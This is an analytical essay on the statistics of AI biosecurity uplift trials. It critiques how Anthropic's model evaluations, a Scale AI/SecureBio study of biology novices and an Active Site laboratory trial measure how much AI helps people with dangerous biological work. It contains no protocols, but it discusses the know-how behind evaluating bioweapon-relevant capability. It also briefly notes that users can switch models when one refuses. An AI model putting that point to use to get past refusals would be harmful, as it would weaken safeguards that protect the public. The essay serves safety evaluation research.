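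A failure count also treats all fatal errors alike. One error might be obvious to any trained biologist who read the protocol, while another might be discovered only after weeks of wasted work. The rubric doesn't measure whether a person could find and repair the errors, which determines whether the plan is usable to them. Anthropic also warns that success at writing a protocol may correlate poorly with success at carrying it out.

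In one of the trials for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic gave 20 molecular biologists with PhDs up to 20 hours over three days to design new biological workflows. One group had the model and the other had only the internet. Anthropic had decided beforehand that the result would be worrying only if the groups differed significantly and at least some participants fully succeeded. The group with the model scored about twice as high as the control group, but the graders did not broadly agree that any single plan was highly creative or likely to work, so the result did not meet the second condition.

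I would trust that two-part criterion more than either part alone. → 

If participants with the model do significantly better than those with only the internet, but none succeed, the model has improved their plans but the plans still fail. If participants succeed and there is no significant difference between the groups, they didn't need the model.

### Comparing one trial with the next

In the next virology trial, people with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures and a score of 0.52. This was worse than people had done with Opus 4.5, although Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as its strongest biology model to date. The virology results are therefore hard to read as a record of how each new model improved on the last.

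The time allowed and the participants changed between trials, as well as the model. Participants had two days in the Opus 4 trial, four in the Opus 4.5 trial and three in the Opus 4.6 trial. Randomizing within each trial does not make its participants comparable with those in another. With about ten people per group, chance alone could explain the apparent decline. If individual failure counts had a standard deviation of 2.5, the averages for two groups of ten using equally good models would often differ by one failure, and the 95% margin on the difference would be about 2.3.

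The published figures for Opus 4.5 also changed. Anthropic gave a score of 0.668 and 5.8 failures in the original card, but 0.61 and 5.6 in the Opus 4.6 card, without explaining the change alongside the new figures. The score fell by about 0.06, roughly six times the amount by which Opus 4.5 had missed the ratio of 2.

Anthropic divides each trial's score by the score of that trial's own control group to reduce the effect of different time limits. If it had divided the Opus 4.5 score by the control score from the two-day Opus 4 trial, the ratio would have been 2.4 instead of 1.97, and it would have crossed the threshold because of the extra time. But participants weren't randomly assigned between the two trials, so comparing the models' ratios still requires assuming that a model multiplies scores by the same factor whoever takes part and however long they have.

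The comparison also combines the random error of four groups. Opus 4.5's ratio is 1.08 times Opus 4's. If the Opus 4 trial also had about ten people per group and scores varied as assumed above, the 95% interval for that figure is about 0.7 to 1.8. The two trials therefore don't show which model helped more. To find out, Anthropic would have to recruit one set of people and randomly assign them to the old model, the new model or the internet alone, with the same task and deadline.

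### Claude Mythos Preview and the move to an absolute standard

The April 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview probably doesn't use such a design. Anthropic lists 12 biologists with Mythos Preview, 10 with Opus 4.6 and 6 with only the internet. But the Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6 failures, the same as in the February card, so it is probably the same group of people. Anthropic also doesn't state whether it assigned participants at random.

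The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical failures. Anthropic reports that this group's protocols were significantly better than the control group's, and better on average than the Opus 4.6 group's. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and all but two participants had at least four critical failures. The best protocol had two critical failures, the same as the best one written with Opus 4.6.

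An average of 4.3 failures would have met the standard Anthropic set for Opus 4.5, which was fewer than 4.5. But in February 2026 Anthropic had lowered the standard to 1.8 failures, or 10% of the possible total, after further analysis and consultation with experts. It argued that the new figure better represents the obstacles people meet when they try to carry out a complex protocol. That is reasonable, since a protocol with four fatal errors doesn't work. If failures are independent, as assumed above, an average of 4.5 implies a flawless protocol about once in 180 attempts, and an average of 1.8 implies about one in seven. But a reader who saw only that both models were "below the threshold" would miss that the later one had met the earlier standard.

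The new standard also measures something different. A ratio describes what the model adds. A limit on the number of failures describes how well people do when they have the model, and nobody needs a control group to check it. This is enough for ruling out a large effect. If p(model) is the share of people who succeed with the model, then

p(model) − p(internet) ≤ p(model),

because p(internet) can't be negative. When almost nobody succeeds with the model, the model can't be responsible for many successes.

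The trial's small size limits how strongly it supports that conclusion. None of the 12 people with Mythos Preview succeeded, but a true success rate of up to 26% would be compatible with that result at the 95% level. Even the best protocol had two fatal errors, which gives some further reassurance. Once some people succeed, the inequality is no longer useful, and only a control group can show how many of them would have succeeded without the model.

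An absolute standard may explain why Anthropic gave the model to twice as many people as it put in the control group, since more people with the model means more chances to see a success. A split of 12 people in the control group and 6 with the model would have been better for estimating a ratio.

Anthropic also ran the model five times as an agent, with extra tools and no human participant. The resulting protocols averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than those of participants who used the model. Five runs are too few to show that the agent was better, but they suggest that participants added little to what the model could write by itself on this task. If so, the trial mostly compares the model's writing with that of biologists using a search engine, and is weaker evidence about whether working with the model makes people more capable.

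### Trials with few controls or none

Some of Anthropic's more recent exercises are called uplift trials but can't estimate D or R. In one, ten PhD-level biologists had up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for a catastrophic biological scenario using Mythos Preview. Anthropic describes no group without the model. Its threshold for a notable result was one plan that graders judged both substantially improved by the model and credibly executable. No plan met both conditions. Graders also found cases where the model had added detail to a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it.

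Experts can assess the second condition because it concerns the plan itself. To assess the first, they have to guess what the same person would have written without the model, and a control group is meant to replace that guess. Participants' own impressions are no more reliable. In a related exercise, several experts reported that Mythos Preview helped most in areas the user knew least about, and one of them cautioned that people may not notice errors outside their own field.

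For Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic had five teams write catastrophic scenarios. Each team had a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had at least one critical gap. Anthropic again describes no control group.

A chemical trial of the same model compared seven PhD chemists who used it with three who used only the internet. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" but no group means. If it meant statistically significant, the two groups' scores must have barely overlapped. A standard rank test would find a significant difference only if the chemists with the model outscored those without it in at least 20 of the 21 possible pairings. Even then, three people give a very poor estimate of how chemists perform without the model, and so of how much it added.

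Another exercise compared biologists with different expertise. Anthropic paired six biologists with experts in using language models, gave each pair Mythos 5, and asked them to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists were plant-disease specialists or worked in teams with such specialists, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs outperformed all the specialist pairs. Anthropic took this to suggest that access to the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

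To test that claim, we would need to know how large the advantage was without the model. The quantity of interest is

[specialists − generalists, without the model] − [specialists − generalists, with the model],

and the exercise measured only the second bracket. The specialists might have had little advantage on this task to begin with. The sample is also tiny: if specialists and generalists were equally good, generalists would take the top two of six places one time in five by chance.

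Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1 with two specialist and three generalist teams, and this time the specialists scored slightly higher. The graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The two exercises suggest that the gap between specialists and generalists is small when both have a strong model and expert help in using it, but they don't measure how much the model narrowed that gap.

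Nobody in either exercise tried the task without the model, but both exercises collected opinions on how that would have gone. The graders of the Mythos 5 exercise estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, while the teams had 16 hours. In the Mythos 5.1 exercise, seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model. These opinions may be right, but even one or two teams with only the internet would have provided a check on them.

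Anthropic doesn't run these trials for every model. It gave Claude Opus 5 only automated tests, reasoning that the model was no more capable than Mythos 5 in this area. Opus 5 matched or slightly exceeded Mythos 5 on some of those tests, but Anthropic judged it the weaker model based on other evidence. Skipping an expensive trial may be sensible when a stronger model has already had one, but readers then have to infer what Opus 5 adds over the internet from benchmarks and from trials of other models.

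## Trials with several models: what access to AI in general adds

Most people who want help from AI can open several models and move between them, and a pooled-access trial lets the treated group do the same. If p(all) is the share of people who would succeed with the whole set of models available, the trial estimates

p(all) − p(internet).

The case for giving participants several models is that a single-model trial leaves out much of what a real user would do. Someone with several models can check one model's answer against another's, try a second model when the first refuses, or pick whichever is best at the task. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, compares 13 models whose weights anyone can download. Reflection's model, Beam, came first on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, eighth on a test of molecular biology and eleventh on a DNA-design task.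 A trial of Beam alone could understate what its users would manage on the DNA-design task, because they could switch to a model that did better.

### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared biology novices who had access to several models with novices who had only the internet. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, ran the study with SecureBio and researchers at Oxford and Berkeley. Participants with AI access could use o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models through one platform. They could also make up to one request an hour to Gemini Deep Research, which writes long reports from web sources. Control participants could search the web but had to avoid Google's AI summaries.

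The first of two cohorts was ten people with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, who answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between the two conditions from task to task, so the comparison didn't depend on one group having more able people. The second cohort was 47 people with technical backgrounds who could program in Python. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one condition, typically for a single long task.

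The tasks came from eight sets. Six were tests with short answers: the Virology Capabilities Test, its two companion tests on human pathogens and molecular biology, LAB-Bench, World Class Bio, and Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general exam. The other two, ABC-Bench and Long-Form Virology, required computer work in several steps. The table gives four of the results.

| Task | Time limit | Internet only | With AI |
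|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours per question | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours per question | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| ABC-Bench, DNA fragment design | 5 hours | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | 13 hours | 58.2% | 53.4% |

People with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. The exception was Long-Form Virology, where the researchers gave every participant the scientific paper behind the task, so the control group already had the most useful thing a model might have found for them. AI access also made no difference on one of the three ABC-Bench tasks, because nobody in either group scored above zero.

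Across all the sets, Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the control group, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. These figures are odds ratios, and odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. To turn an odds ratio, OR, into a ratio of accuracies, we need the control group's accuracy, p:

ratio of accuracies = OR ÷ (1 − p + p × OR).

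The control group's accuracy was about 5%, so the odds ratio implies that accuracy with AI was 3.6 times as high (interval 2.4 to 5.3). This fits the rise that the researchers report, from about 5% to over 17%. Novices with AI still got about five answers in six wrong. If the control group's accuracy had been 50%, the same odds ratio would have meant an accuracy of 81% with AI, or 1.6 times as high.

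Chance can't plausibly explain an effect this large, but the interval is easy to over-interpret. Although the study covers many questions, the first cohort's roughly 390 answers all came from the same ten people, who represent few kinds of novice. Some participants in both cohorts had already worked on testing or prompting language models, which might have made them better than most novices at getting help. Alternation could also have made AI look less useful than it was, because participants could use virology they learned from a model on one question to answer the next question without it.

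The researchers also looked for signs that safeguards had got in the way, and found none in the notes of 89.6% of the participants with AI. Some of these participants may have met a refusal without writing about it. Scale AI's own summary of the study nevertheless describes the result as nearly 90% "indicating no meaningful barriers".

### Models that did better alone

On most of the tests, the best model scored higher by itself than the novices who could use it. On the molecular biology test, it scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%, so a novice who had submitted the model's answers would have done nearly twice as well. On LAB-Bench, the model scored 60.5% and novices with AI scored 42.2%.

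Comparing the novices with the best model is a little unfair, because the researchers identified that model by scoring the answers, and participants didn't have those scores. But on the human pathogen test, novices with AI did only about as well as the average model (41.3% versus 41.1%).

The participants' notes suggest a reason. Of those with AI, 83% tried to verify the models' answers, and 52% were unsure which model to trust. One participant got contradictory answers from Claude and Gemini on a virology question and had to do outside research to settle it. One reason to run a pooled-access trial is that participants can check models against each other, but someone who doesn't know the subject may be unable to tell which model is right. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

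On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model scored 21.1%, but this is weak evidence that combining models helped. There were just 18 questions, so five right answers would give 27.8% and four would give 22.2%. Some participants had also found exam questions online, which led the researchers to stop that part of the study early.

The pooled-access effect therefore depends on how well people use the models, as well as on how good the models are.

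### Did novices beat experts?

Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of the tests, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. The experts could use any resource except AI and colleagues, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Novices had up to 90 minutes on the virology, human pathogen and molecular biology tests, and up to six hours per task on World Class Bio, where one task can contain several questions.

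The extra time can't be the whole explanation. Novices without AI had the same 90 minutes, and their answers hardly improved over that time. But an expert knows what to look up and can recognise a useful paper, so another hour could help an expert much more than a novice.

The leads are also small given the number of questions. On the virology test, novices with AI scored 27.7% and experts 22.2%. If novices with AI answered about 60 questions, the standard error of their score is 5.8 percentage points, slightly more than the 5.5-point lead. On the human pathogen test, the lead was 10.3 points, with a standard error of about 7.8. The experts' lead on the molecular biology test, 32.5% to 25.3%, is just as uncertain.

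The study supports the claim that, on some written tests, AI brought novices with plenty of time to about the level of experts with little time. Scale AI's summary opens with a broader claim, that years of biology study can sometimes "be approximated in hours with an LLM". To find out whether novices with AI outperform experts, the researchers would have to give both groups the same questions and the same time. They would also need a group of experts with AI to find out whether AI narrows the gap between novices and experts.

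### Why the result belongs to no single model

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists the 4.16 in a table with 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. These figures don't show that several models help more than one, because the 4.16 is an odds ratio for correct answers with a whole set of models, while the other two are ratios of the grades that people's plans received in trials of one model each.

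The term "marginal uplift" causes a similar confusion because it can mean what AI adds compared with the internet or what one more model adds to the existing ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes human trials as measuring marginal uplift directly, citing the Scale AI and SecureBio study as an example. That study measures uplift compared with the internet, not what one more model adds.

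Suppose a pooled-access trial includes several existing models and one new one, and success rises from 10% to 30%. We can split the effect into two parts:

p(all) − p(internet) = [p(existing) − p(internet)] + [p(all) − p(existing)].

The second bracket is the new model's marginal effect. The trial measures only the sum, and very different splits give the same total. Here are two invented worlds:

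| What people have | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 10% | 10% |
| Internet and existing models | 30% | 10% |
| Internet and new model | 30% | 30% |
| Internet and all models | 30% | 30% |

In world A, the existing models already add all 20 points, and the new model adds nothing more. In world B, the existing models are useless for this task, and the new model adds all 20. The pooled-access trial gives 10% and 30% in both worlds, however many people take part. A single-model trial of the new model gives the same results, so it can't distinguish the two worlds either. They differ only in the row for people with the existing models, and neither trial includes such a group.

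How many of the 20 points each model adds depends on the order in which the models arrive. If two models are perfect substitutes, the first adds 20 points and the second adds nothing. The Shapley value, a formula economists use for such cases, averages over all possible orders and would assign each model 10 points. That may be a reasonable way to divide responsibility, but it doesn't predict the effect of releasing a model. When a developer decides whether to release a model, the others are already available, so the relevant figure is what the new model adds when it comes last.

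### Sorting people by the model they chose

In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, the researchers assigned access only to the whole set of models, and participants chose which ones to use. The platform logged every message, so the people who used a given model can be compared with those who didn't, but this is as unreliable as comparing people who chose to use AI with people who didn't.

Suppose all the models are equally good. Half the participants are skilled and succeed 40% of the time with any of them, and the other half succeed 10% of the time. If 80% of the skilled people choose the newest model but only 20% of the others do, its users will succeed 34% of the time, compared with 16% for everyone else. The newest model will seem to raise the success rate by 18 percentage points, even though it is no better than the others. It can also look worse than it is, if people turn to it only when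 the other models haven't helped and so use it on the hardest questions.

Researchers can adjust for participants' skill if they measure it beforehand, but they are unlikely to measure everything that makes a person prefer one model. Message counts are also a poor measure of how much each model helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 33.5% of the messages in the study, but it didn't necessarily provide a third of the benefit, since one good answer from another model may have mattered more than twenty routine exchanges.

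### When a new model arrives midway

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 about halfway through data collection, and the researchers added it to the platform. This kept the study close to real conditions, where people get new models as they come out. It also means the result averages over two sets of models.

Zhang and colleagues say that only 11% of participants used Opus 4, and that it had no significant effect on the results. With so few users, a non-significant result was likely however much the model helped them. If Opus 4 had raised its users' accuracy by 10 percentage points, the average across all participants would have risen by about 1 point, far too little for a study of this size to detect. The finding suggests that Opus 4 contributed little to the 4.16, but it doesn't show how much the model helped the people who used it.

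Comparing results before and after the new model's arrival could mislead even if everyone had switched to it, because participants get better with practice and the control group can correct for only part of that. If accuracy were 15% with AI and 5% without it before the release, and 20% and 6% afterwards, the gap would have grown from 10 points to 14. The control group's improvement accounts for growing familiarity with the questions, but the 4-point increase in the gap could come from the new model or from two months of practice at using AI.

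The same problem arises in the study by Gupta and colleagues, even though the models stayed the same. Some participants wrote an attack plan without AI on the first day and revised it with a model on the second. The researchers treat the improvement as the model's effect on revision. But nobody revised a plan without the model, so the measured effect includes any improvement that a second day of work alone would have produced.

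The simplest solution is to keep the set of models fixed. Some practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues want AI companies to guarantee access to unchanged versions for the length of a study. That would be harder for a long trial. In the eight-week laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), participants gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 during the trial. If researchers want to include new models, they can randomly choose the date each participant gets them. On any given day, some participants will have the new model and others won't, and the two groups will be comparable.

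One of Paskov's interviewees suggested using companies' staggered launches in the same way. This works well if the company picks the first users by lottery. If paying customers get the model first, the comparison again mixes the effect of the model with differences between the people who have it and those who don't.

### Designs that separate one model's contribution

To measure what a new model adds, researchers can randomly assign people to use either the full set of models or the full set without the new one. In the invented example, about 60 people per group would be enough to distinguish world A from world B. Showing that a model adds little takes many more people. If the model adds nothing and both groups succeed 30% of the time, a trial needs about 1,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a contribution of 5 percentage points or more. This comparison doesn't require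 an internet-only group, though including one shows how much the existing models already help.

A trial needs fewer participants if each person works in both conditions. The Scale AI platform could have done this with little extra effort by hiding one model on a random selection of each person's AI-assisted tasks. Researchers also have to stop participants from using the hidden model elsewhere, which is difficult when it is already on the market. This isn't a problem before release, because the developer controls who has access.

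To study many models at once, researchers can randomly decide whether each participant gets access to each one. With five models there are 32 possible sets, and every participant's result helps to estimate the contribution of all five. But the estimate for each model is an average over sets in which many of the others are missing, so it will usually overstate what a new release adds if the models can substitute for each other.

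A less restrictive design leaves participants free to choose and randomizes only which model opens by default. Suppose 70% of people use the new model when it is the default and 30% when it isn't, and the success rate is 2 percentage points higher among those given it as the default. If the default affects success only by changing who uses the model, then using the new model raises success by 2 ÷ (0.7 − 0.3) = 5 percentage points among people whose choice depended on the default. Those people may differ from people who would have sought out the new model anyway, as a determined attacker probably would.

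Before releasing Beam, Reflection ran a small trial with another design. It tested whether Beam gave novices more help than Kimi K3, an existing open model, in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Such a trial estimates the effect of having Beam instead of Kimi K3. The effect of releasing Beam can be very different if the models have different strengths, because people can then use both. Suppose a task has two difficult steps, and each model helps with only one of them. People might succeed 10% of the time with either model alone and 30% of the time with both. The trial would show no difference between the models, but the release would raise the success rate by 20 percentage points. The trial can also overstate the effect of a release. If a third available model was already as useful as Beam, releasing Beam would add nothing, even if it beat Kimi K3 in the trial.

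## Written answers and laboratory work: how the measured outcome changes the result

The trials described so far ended with people handing in text or computer files, which hurt nobody by themselves. Researchers can measure success at four points on the way to actual harm:

- **An answer.** The person correctly answers a question, for example about why an experiment went wrong.
- **A plan.** The person writes a plan that graders consider workable.
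- **A physical task.** The person does the work and ends up with the right product.
- **An effect on a victim.** Someone falls ill, loses money or changes their mind.

Some tests fall between written answers and laboratory work. In the benchmark *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), models plan the assembly of DNA and a simulator checks whether the plan would work. This check is stricter than a grader's opinion, but the simulator can't reproduce every variation in materials and handling, and *BenchBench-Cloning* acknowledges that it did not measure results in the laboratory. The simulator also reports only the first error that would stop the work, so a failed plan might contain others.

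A large gain in written plans can turn into a small gain in finished work. The chance that someone completes a task is

P(workable plan) × P(completes the work, given a workable plan).

AI's effect on laboratory success has to be measured directly, because it can be smaller or larger than the effect on written plans. Suppose 5% of novices using only the internet find a workable plan, and 40% of those complete the work, so 2% of all novices succeed. AI raises the share with a workable plan to 15%. If the additional people are just as good at carrying out a plan, 6% of all novices succeed, so laboratory success also triples. But people who can't find a plan by themselves may also be worse in the laboratory. If only 5% of the additional people complete the work, the overall success rate rises from 2% to 2.5%, an increase of a quarter. The physical gain can also be larger than the written one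 if a model adds little to the plan but helps people fix problems as they work.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran a trial in the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people from the Boston area, most of them undergraduates. Participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory techniques, though half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet.

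Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. The cell, DNA and virus tasks formed the core sequence, which stands in for building a virus from its genetic code. Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items, and they could attempt each task as often as they liked.

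In this pooled-access trial, the group with AI could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all without safety classifiers. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before they were randomly assigned to groups. The researchers blocked AI tools for the control group, including the AI summaries in search engines. Four control participants still reported using AI occasionally, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions. The staff who tested the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

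| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence (all three core tasks) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| DNA assembly | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

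Five people in the internet-only group completed the core sequence, compared with four in the AI group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, with a P value of 0.059.

The laboratory work was also easier than a real attempt would be. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of using the product of one in the next. But a real attacker could take much longer than eight weeks.

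### One dataset, several answers

Someone could cite this trial as evidence that AI made novices slightly worse, made them about 1.4 times as successful, or helped them at nearly every step. Each claim has a basis in the data, but each refers to a different quantity.

The first refers to the core sequence, which the researchers registered in advance as their primary outcome. Active Site chose it because failing any one of the three tasks would prevent someone from making a virus. But only nine people completed it, so the result is very sensitive to chance. If two more people with AI had succeeded, the risk ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79.

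Those nine people were probably unusual, too. Participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, so completing the core sequence meant succeeding at both DNA assembly and virus production. If success at those two tasks had been unrelated, about 2.2% of the control group (0.184 × 0.118), or fewer than two people, would have managed both, but five did. A few able participants seem to have done well at everything, and the primary outcome depends heavily on how many of them were assigned to each group by chance.

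The result also depends on which participants the analysis includes. The figures in the table include everyone and count dropouts as not having finished. Hong and colleagues also looked at the 128 people, 64 in each group, who met the attendance requirement, which for most meant at least 35 sessions. Among them, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025).

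The estimated effect barely changed, however, with a risk ratio of 1.28 instead of 1.25. Only four of the 25 excluded people had succeeded at cell culture, two from each group, so the exclusion mostly removed failures from both groups. The P value crossing 0.05 means little. The researchers also tested four individual tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect, four independent tests would still produce at least one P value below 0.05 about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95^4).

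The time participants took gives somewhat stronger evidence that AI helped with cell culture. People with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average (P = 0.02) in an analysis that capped everyone's time at 53 days and estimated what the effect would have been if nobody had dropped out. The core sequence showed no such difference.

### The combined estimate and the 22 steps

The figure of 1.4 comes from an analysis that the researchers added after seeing how few people had finished. They fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once. It assumes that each participant has a general level of ability that affects every task, and that AI's effects on the tasks are related. Results from the other tasks can therefore help estimate AI's effect on a task with few successes.

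For the core sequence, this model gives a risk ratio of 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35), compared with 0.79 in the raw data. The estimate moved above 1 because the AI group did better on most of the individual tasks, and the model gives that pattern more weight than the results of the nine people who finished the whole sequence.

The researchers also used it to predict AI's effect for new participants on a new, "typical" task of this kind. That gives the risk ratio of 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. The upper limit matches the one for the primary outcome by coincidence. Five tasks are a small basis for deciding what is typical, and the researchers chose the method after the fact, but I would treat the result as a reasonable best guess about laboratory tasks in mid-2025.

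For the third claim, Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, such as starting the task, requesting materials and requesting the correct ones. At 21 of the steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI got that far. The steps are far from independent, because someone who never starts a task misses every later step in it, and the same people appear in all four tasks. A result that lopsided in AI's favour is therefore more likely to arise by chance than the roughly one in 180,000 trials expected if the steps were independent and AI made no difference. When the researchers analysed how far each person got, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

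The count also depends on where the steps are set. Active Site's own summary gives it as 16 out of 17. For virus production, ten people in each group reached an intermediate milestone that the researchers had registered in advance. The step analysis used a less demanding threshold at that point, and the AI group did better on it.

Getting further without finishing could still matter for safety. A person who reaches the last step after eight weeks might finish in twelve, while someone who never worked out which materials to request probably wouldn't. The trial ended before anyone could test this.

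### What the null result excludes

Based on pilot simulations, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. About 75 people per group would have given the trial 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it existed.

The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected, and only 6.6% of the control group succeeded. With a success rate that low, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success, raising the rate to 12.3%. Even if AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to 17.4%, the trial would have missed the effect about one time in four.

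The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that AI had no effect. The 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. That excludes the 21.6-point gain the researchers had planned for and the 15-point gain forecasters had predicted, but not a gain of 5 points, which would have nearly doubled the control group's success rate.

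The interval for the risk ratio extends to 2.62, which is compatible with the upper limit of 6.9 points for the difference because the control group's true success rate is uncertain. If that rate were 4%, a ratio of 2.62 would mean a success rate of 10.5% with AI, a gain of 6.5 points. Multiplying the observed rate of 6.6% by 2.62 gives 17%, a gain of more than 10 points, but this treats the observed rate as exact. Someone who needs to know how many more people would succeed should use the difference.

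Narrowing these ranges would require a much larger trial. With the same one-sided test, researchers would need more than 300 people per group for 80% power to detect a doubling of the odds on the core sequence, and about 1,200 to detect a risk ratio of 1.42. METR (2026), an article by one of the trial's authors, puts the cost of the Active Site study at $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for the LAB-Bench benchmark. It argues that skilled staff are harder to find than money, since a team of four had to work on the study for more than a year.

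Researchers could also choose tasks that more people can finish. This has its own problem, as an earlier and much smaller study showed.

### The Los Alamos pilot

The pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* took place at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a job that took about three days. Five could use the internet and ChatGPT with OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five could use only the internet. Everyone could make two attempts.

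| Outcome | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Chemical analysis confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Depending on the row, people with AI were 3, 1.3 or 1.5 times as successful. With only five people per group, none of these figures is strong evidence that AI helped. Even the largest difference, three successes against one, would arise by chance about a quarter of the time if AI made no difference. The difference would be statistically significant only if four people with AI succeeded and nobody without it did, or if all five with AI succeeded and at most one without it did.

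The task was also too easy to show a large gain. When 60% of the control group finishes, the risk ratio can't exceed 1.67. The success rate was high partly because an expert helped anyone in either group who got stuck. The pilot therefore compared AI plus some expert help with the internet plus some expert help. Such help probably narrows the gap, because some people using only the internet would otherwise have stayed stuck.

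The Los Alamos researchers argue that studies of this kind should aim for detailed observation instead of statistical power. In their early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk often told people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The text-based model seemed to avoid that problem, but participants complained that its long answers slowed the work down. Observations like these can show how AI helps or hinders people, but not how much difference it makes overall, which someone still has to estimate for a release decision.

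Their most useful proposal is to split a task into segments and let every participant attempt each one, even after failing the one before. A person who chose the wrong materials would then get the right ones and carry on. In the Active Site trial, a participant who made a bad choice early in the DNA task could spend weeks on laboratory work that had no chance of succeeding.

### Why was the gain so much larger on paper?

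Zhang and colleagues found that AI made novices about 3.6 times as accurate on written biology tasks (an odds ratio of 4.16). In the laboratory study, which used AI from roughly the same period, the predicted success rate on a typical task was only 1.42 times as high with AI as without it. The two studies shared several models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The control group's high success rates explain part of this gap. As in the Los Alamos pilot, they limited the possible risk ratio to 1.8 for cell culture and about 1.3 for measuring liquids. Only the harder tasks left room for a 3.6-fold gain.

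The trial was too small to distinguish a modest benefit from none, but it was large enough to make a gain as large as the one on written tasks unlikely for most of the harder laboratory work. The 95% intervals for DNA assembly, virus production and the core sequence all end below 3.6, the figure for written tasks. Only the interval for measuring RNA includes it.

The most common explanation is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to put into words. Participants' responses give this some support. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and a video can show a technique that text can only describe. Over the eight weeks, people with AI also became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

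The results across tasks suggest that manual skill is not the main obstacle to AI's usefulness. Cell culture depends on careful handling and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, yet more than half of the control group taught themselves to do it, and it is the task with the clearest evidence that AI helped. AI made no apparent difference to DNA assembly, where much of the difficulty is in reading genetic sequences on a computer.

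*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the term "tacit knowledge" is too broad. It estimates that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. Some of its evidence comes from students, who have teachers and working laboratories, so it doesn't show how fast someone would learn alone. The cell culture result is better evidence for the paper's view, because those participants had no teacher.

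The models may have given wrong answers. For a project by SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They concentrated on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and then assemble them.

The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having requested the correct materials, and 12 of them completed the task. But many had requested several pieces of DNA, of which only some were correct. The notebooks showed that 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt, including four whom the original analysis had already marked as wrong and left out of the 56. Another four chose the right pieces but an unsuitable method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 did, so the success rate at the hands-on stage was 41% rather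 than 21%.

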